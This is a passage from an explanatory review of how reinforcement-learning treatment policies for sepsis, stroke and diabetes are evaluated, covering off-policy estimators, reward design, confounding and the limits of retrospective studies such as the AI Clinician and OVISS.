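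Luo and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the estimate of how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. Patients who received an unusual treatment get the largest weights, and the estimate was least accurate for those patients. Adjusting the probabilities with a standard calibration method made the largest weights even larger. They did find groups of patients for whom RL scored higher than both the doctors and a program trained to imitate them, and considered this promising, but those scores came from the methods they had just shown to be unreliable.

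Nobody knows the true value of an untried policy in real patients, so a simulation is a cleaner test of evaluation methods. The 2024 benchmark *EpiCare* tested five common methods on simulated courses of treatment, and several performed inadequately there too.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Many researchers now use fitted Q-evaluation, which does not multiply weights. It estimates a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward if a patient in state *s* receives treatment *a* now and the new policy's treatments from then on. The computer starts with a rough guess for *Q*. For every recorded step, it calculates a target from the reward *r* and the patient's next state *s′*:

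$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi_e(a' \mid s')\, Q(s', a') .$$

It then fits a new *Q* to these targets, usually with a neural network, and repeats the process until *Q* stops changing much. The policy's value is the average prediction for patients at the start of their stays.

The method can use every patient's record, because even a patient whose doctors disagreed with the policy provides information about what happens after each treatment. But it requires the state to contain everything relevant and the network to predict well for treatments that doctors rarely gave to similar patients. If no severely ill patient went untreated, the network has to extrapolate from other cases. Its errors also feed into the targets for earlier steps. The estimates can look precise because researchers often calculate uncertainty by resampling patients while keeping the fitted network fixed, which leaves out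 the network's own error.

Recent work on language models shows problems with both approaches. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate doctors' doses. At each step the model proposes eight treatments, and a separate network trained on patient outcomes picks one. They scored this policy and several others on 500 MIMIC-III patients, counting survival as +1 and death as −1.

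| Policy | Effective sample size (Kish), of 500 | Doubly robust value | Fitted Q value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (estimated) | 500 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Random doses | 1.0 | −1.50 | 0.40 |
| Neural network in the style of the AI Clinician | 1.0 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Language model without sepsis training | 2.1 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Trained language model with selection | 1.9 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

For the network in the style of the AI Clinician, one patient carried more than 99.9% of the final weight. One of the two methods gives this network a positive value and the other does not, and the doubly robust method gives random doses an impossible value, below −1. Even a separate network trained only to copy doctors' doses had an effective sample size of just 2.5, because small differences between its doses and doctors' estimated habits multiplied over the stay.

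Pei and colleagues emphasize that their policy outperformed the doctors under both methods. But the doubly robust method starts from the fitted Q predictions, so the two results are not independent. They also differ on the size of the benefit. In this group 15% of patients died, and if stays kept their average length, a value of 0.88 would mean about 2% mortality and a value of 0.69 about 13%. The recorded deaths provide another check, because they put the doctors' true value at roughly 0.64. The fitted Q-evaluation estimate was off by about 0.07, more than half of the 0.12 advantage it gave the new policy. Pei and colleagues caution that their values are not estimates of changes in mortality.

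They also tested the policy on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing. To keep it close to practice there, they blended its recommendations with what the local doctors usually did until the effective sample size in a validation group was at least 10 patients, or a tenth of the group if that was larger. The doubly robust estimate of the policy's advantage over the doctors was 0.058, with an uncertainty range of −0.043 to 0.172, which includes zero. The estimate in MIMIC-III was 0.214. The Beijing patients were much sicker and the policy controlled only vasopressors, so the blending may not explain the whole drop. Still, the policy had no clear advantage in the one comparison where enough patients supported the estimate.

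## Reward choice and behaviour in real hospitals

An algorithm with complete records and plenty of comparable patients can still recommend bad treatment, because it maximises whatever reward its designers chose. Gottesman and colleagues therefore ask, as the third question in their commentary, whether a system will behave as intended once doctors use it. Their example is a system rewarded only for reaching blood pressure targets. It can increase its reward by giving more vasopressor, with no penalty if the excess harms the patient later.

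If the reward is one point for every four-hour step with adequate pressure, a patient who recovers and leaves intensive care after 10 steps earns at most 10 points. A patient on heavy doses who survives for 20 steps and then dies can earn almost 20, so the algorithm would rank the second course of treatment higher.

### Two learned policies that went wrong

The preprint describes two failures that were not caused by a badly chosen reward. In the first, the algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the highest SOFA scores, which measure organ failure from 0 to 24. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the records linked aggressive treatment with death and contained almost no examples of less aggressive treatment. According to Gottesman and colleagues, the algorithm favoured options that doctors rarely or never tried because these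 might be better than treatments with known poor results.

Chance can produce the same error when few patients went untreated. If 60% of these patients would die without treatment and the records contain only two who went untreated, there is a 16% chance that both survived. Withholding treatment would then look perfect. Such flukes will be common when an algorithm compares 25 treatments in hundreds of states, and the algorithm picks the treatment with the highest estimate in each state.

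In the second failure, the algorithm controlled only the decision to intubate, which means putting a patient on a ventilator through a tube in the windpipe. It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more care and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers let it choose fluids and vasopressors as well, the overuse disappeared.

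### Survival or blood pressure

The AI Clinician was rewarded only for survival, which Jeter and colleagues thought was a mistake. Fluids and vasopressors briefly correct low blood pressure but do not treat the infection, so doctors judge them partly by their immediate effect. Without a reward for adequate pressure, the critics argued, the system could not learn how doses relate to pressure and might give vasopressors to patients who did not need them. Their best argument is about timing, because a vasopressor acts within minutes but the reward may depend on a death 90 days later, after many other decisions. The preprint supports them on this point, saying that a single reward at the end makes individual decisions hard to assess, while in diabetes researchers could reward good blood sugar at every step.

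Komorowski and colleagues replied that long-term survival is what matters to patients and that good readings do not reliably predict it. They cited randomised trials that had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets in sepsis, and trials on blood pressure, urine output and oxygenation as evidence that improving such measurements can worsen survival. They added that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good".

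This is a strong case against rewarding blood pressure alone. But the trials compared higher targets with lower ones, so they do not show that very low pressure is harmless. A designer could reward survival and still penalise dangerously low pressure.

Jeter and colleagues also accused the developers of hypocrisy, saying that in a recent *Nature Medicine* commentary the developers had criticised the omission of short-term rewards. But the article they cited is by other people, and the commentary that three of the developers did co-write warns of the opposite mistake.

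Designers can also reward progress without changing the goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the conditions for this in 1999. The designer gives each state a score Φ(*s*), for example according to blood pressure, and adds the following to the reward at each step:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .$$

These additions raise the reward when the patient's score improves and lower it when the score falls. If the score, Φ, is zero once the stay is over, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Such additions can help a neural network learn from sparse outcomes, but they would not have changed the AI Clinician's recommendations, because it calculated the best policy for its table directly. To change them, the designers would have had to reward blood pressure for its own sake.

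In a 2025 position paper, *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call reward design the bottleneck for RL in clinical decisions. They argue that games come with a score, while researchers in medicine have to construct, check and interpret one. They want researchers to benchmark reward designs and publish them as contributions in their own right. This would help, but even a perfect reward would not have increased the number of matching patients in the preprint, which was 25.

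Researchers could instead infer the reward from what doctors do, a method called inverse RL. The 2020 review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* points out that this method assumes the doctors' decisions were optimal. If they were, the algorithm would have little to improve.

### When the reward measures severity

Rewarding a long-term outcome is also a problem because the outcome depends heavily on how ill the patient was at the start. Kihun Rhee investigated this in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (August 2026), using records of 44,894 stroke patients from a registry of 20 Korean hospitals. The algorithm chose among six treatment options, mostly combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. Most of the reward came from the patient's score on the modified Rankin Scale three months later, which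 runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

Because sicker patients also receive more intensive treatment, an evaluation can mistake the link between severity and outcome for an effect of treatment, a problem Rhee calls reward-embedded confounding. To test for it, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's score from 743 baseline features, none of them treatments. The predictions accounted for 70% of the variation in scores. Rhee then rewarded only the difference between the actual score *Y* and the prediction:

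$$r = -\,\frac{Y - \hat f(x_0)}{6} .$$

Here *x*₀ stands for the baseline features and *f̂*(*x*₀) for the predicted score. Suppose a severely ill patient has a predicted score of 4.5 and ends with a score of 4, while a mildly ill patient has a predicted score of 1 and ends with a score of 2. A reward based on the raw score is −0.67 for the first patient and −0.33 for the second. After the subtraction, the reward is +0.08 for the first patient, who did better than expected, and −0.17 for the second, who did worse.

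Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate how much the learned policy would gain over the doctors under each reward.

| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month score | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Three-month score, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Predicted three-month score subtracted | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Predicted score and predicted deterioration both subtracted | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
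| One-year score | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Predicted one-year score subtracted | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

The penalty applied to patients whose neurological condition worsened markedly within 72 hours. It produced the strongest three-month result, a gain of +0.0101, but the full correction reduced this to +0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even a gain of +0.0101 is only about 6% of a point on the Rankin scale, since one point equals 0.167 here.

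A patient's predicted score is fixed at the start, like Φ(*s*₀), so subtracting it changes the total by the same amount under every policy. If the evaluation had fully adjusted for severity, the gap between any given policy and the doctors would have stayed the same. Some of the drop may have other causes, because a new reward can produce a new policy and the corrected reward also left out extra terms for death and near-complete recovery. Still, the result suggests that the evaluation had not separated the effects of severity from those of treatment.

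The study is limited to one registry of specialist hospitals that follow guidelines closely, which leaves little room for improvement. Because 98.3% of patient features were the same at both decisions, the study hardly tests long sequences. Rhee is the sole author and works for JLK, a medical AI company. The correction may also remove some real treatment effect, because doctors choose drugs partly based on the same baseline features that predict the outcome. Rhee estimates this loss at 27% at most. Allowing for a loss that large would raise the result from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, still less than 3% of a Rankin point.

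### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), combined the two sides' preferred rewards. It examined when doctors should add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The reward combined hospital mortality with blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and blood lactate, which tends to rise in severe shock. The researchers trained the algorithm on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested its rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

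The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the outside patients, while their doctors started it in 31%. It would have started the drug at a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When treatment matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The design could have favoured vasopressin even if the drug did not save lives. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so if the reward favours lower norepinephrine doses, starting vasopressin earns reward whether or not the patient survives. The algorithm also decided only whether to start vasopressin. As in the preprint's intubation example, it may have learned to recognise patients who needed more help and chosen vasopressin for them because it had no other treatment to choose. Training an algorithm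 that could also adjust norepinephrine and fluids would test this explanation.

The link with mortality also lost statistical significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted all parts of the reward equally or used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. They calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the link if it changed both the likelihood of following the rule and mortality by a little over 45%. Severity of illness could plausibly have effects that large. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, attributes survival mainly to how sick patients were when they started vasopressin, not to the exact timing.

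Randomised trials give another reason to doubt the mortality result. In the VANISH trial, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026). That is below the OVISS figure. Yet The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for intensive-care doctors, notes that earlier trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant mortality benefit. VANISH did find less need for dialysis and similar kidney support, and patients treated in line with the OVISS rule also needed less, so the kidney result has better support than the mortality result.

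Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care specialist, told CHEST Physician that the study by Kalimouttou and colleagues does not show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians do (*Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*). The researchers say that bedside use would require randomised trials.

### Inspection by clinicians

Both papers by Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to examine what a policy recommends and why. The preprint suggests changing a patient's measurements to see whether the recommendation changes in the expected direction. Researchers can also look for the measurements that best predict when the policy disagrees with doctors, since dependence on something clinically irrelevant is a warning sign. The preprint also recommends involving clinicians from the beginning, to check whether the states correspond to meaningful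 groups of patients and whether the reward reflects what clinicians want for those patients.

The AI Clinician's developers did something similar. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict from patients' measurements whether doctors had given a drug and whether the AI Clinician would have recommended it. They then ranked the measurements by importance to each prediction and concluded that the system relied mainly on sensible clinical factors.

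Jeter and colleagues objected that such a ranking cannot explain any single dose. They imagined a policy that copies doctors for most patients but withdraws treatment from those with many chronic illnesses. A ranking for that policy would show only that chronic illness mattered. They also claimed that the rankings for the doctors and the AI Clinician should have been nearly identical, and attributed the differences to randomness in the method.

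Komorowski and colleagues agreed that their method does not explain decisions for individual patients. They were right to reject the second objection, since the two forests predicted different decisions. They also said the imaginary policy showed the value of their method, because the method would reveal that chronic illness drove the decisions. But it would not reveal whether the policy gave chronically ill patients more treatment or less. Doctors might well consider chronic illness a sensible factor and approve a policy that abandons the patients who have it. It would be better to show doctors the recommended doses for individual patients.

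Sepsis policies have done poorly in such checks, according to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024). Its abstract reports that studies with clinicians suggest the policies' recommendations are often spurious, even when retrospective scores predict fewer deaths. In the paper's preliminary experiments, information about treatments did not significantly improve predictions of how a patient's illness would change. If that holds more widely, the records may contain too little variety to teach an algorithm which treatment works best.

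### Other hospitals and later years

"Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare" warns that a policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if treatment standards change. In the OVISS data, for example, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14 in the California hospitals that supplied the training data and 0.6 in a Pittsburgh hospital network. The rule's tendency to start vasopressin at low norepinephrine doses may therefore partly reflect Californian practice.

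Rhee trained a policy on patients from before a 2018 guideline update. It matched only 65.4% of later treatment decisions, which Rhee took as confirmation that practice had shifted. But policies trained on all years matched doctors 61.5% or 72% of the time, depending on how Rhee divided the treatment into steps. Practice may have shifted, but the 65.4% figure alone does not show by how much.

Records also differ between hospitals, and "Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare" warns that errors in recording or processing can corrupt the reward. In the stroke study, part of the reward depended on a severity score taken after 24 hours. About 80% of the records lacked this score, and the program gave those patients zero for that part. In the Philips database, the AI Clinician's developers found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions. Many hospitals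 had not recorded drug infusion rates at all.

Jeter and colleagues pointed out that only 2.3% of the patients in that database reached the final analysis and questioned the quality of the rest. Komorowski and colleagues replied that excluding hospitals with unreliable records was the soundest approach. That is reasonable for a retrospective study, but it means the test covered only hospitals whose records suited the system.

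### Tests in simulators and patients

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, tested policies on 30 virtual diabetes patients in a simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal studies. A program standing in for a competent doctor produced the training records by adjusting insulin at irregular intervals. The researchers trained three algorithms on the original records and on versions divided into regular intervals, then let each policy treat the virtual patients.

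Every policy trained on four-hour summaries did worse than the program that had produced the records. Some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. On two-hour and four-hour summaries, fitted Q-evaluation hid the problem by predicting results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

One cause also appears in real intensive-care data. Frost and colleagues found that pairing each state with the treatment in the following window, as Sun and Tang did, can reverse cause and effect. If a doctor sees high blood sugar and raises the insulin within the same window, the summary makes the high reading seem to result from the new dose. This happened in more than 70% of such pairs from patients on insulin infusions.

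The experiment gives reason for concern about sepsis research, where four-hour steps are standard, but it does not measure how much damage they do there. The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The three algorithms also learned directly from the records, without a transition table like the AI Clinician's.

Tests on real patients remain rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026 and found that 45 used only past records, two used simulators, and three reached a prospective trial in people, one of them on insulin for diabetes. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, still calls for prospective tests focused on safety before such systems guide treatment. An August 2026 study of steroids, *Optimization of glucocorticoid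 administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, also used only past records and described its policy as a source of hypotheses. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published results from a randomised trial of the AI Clinician.
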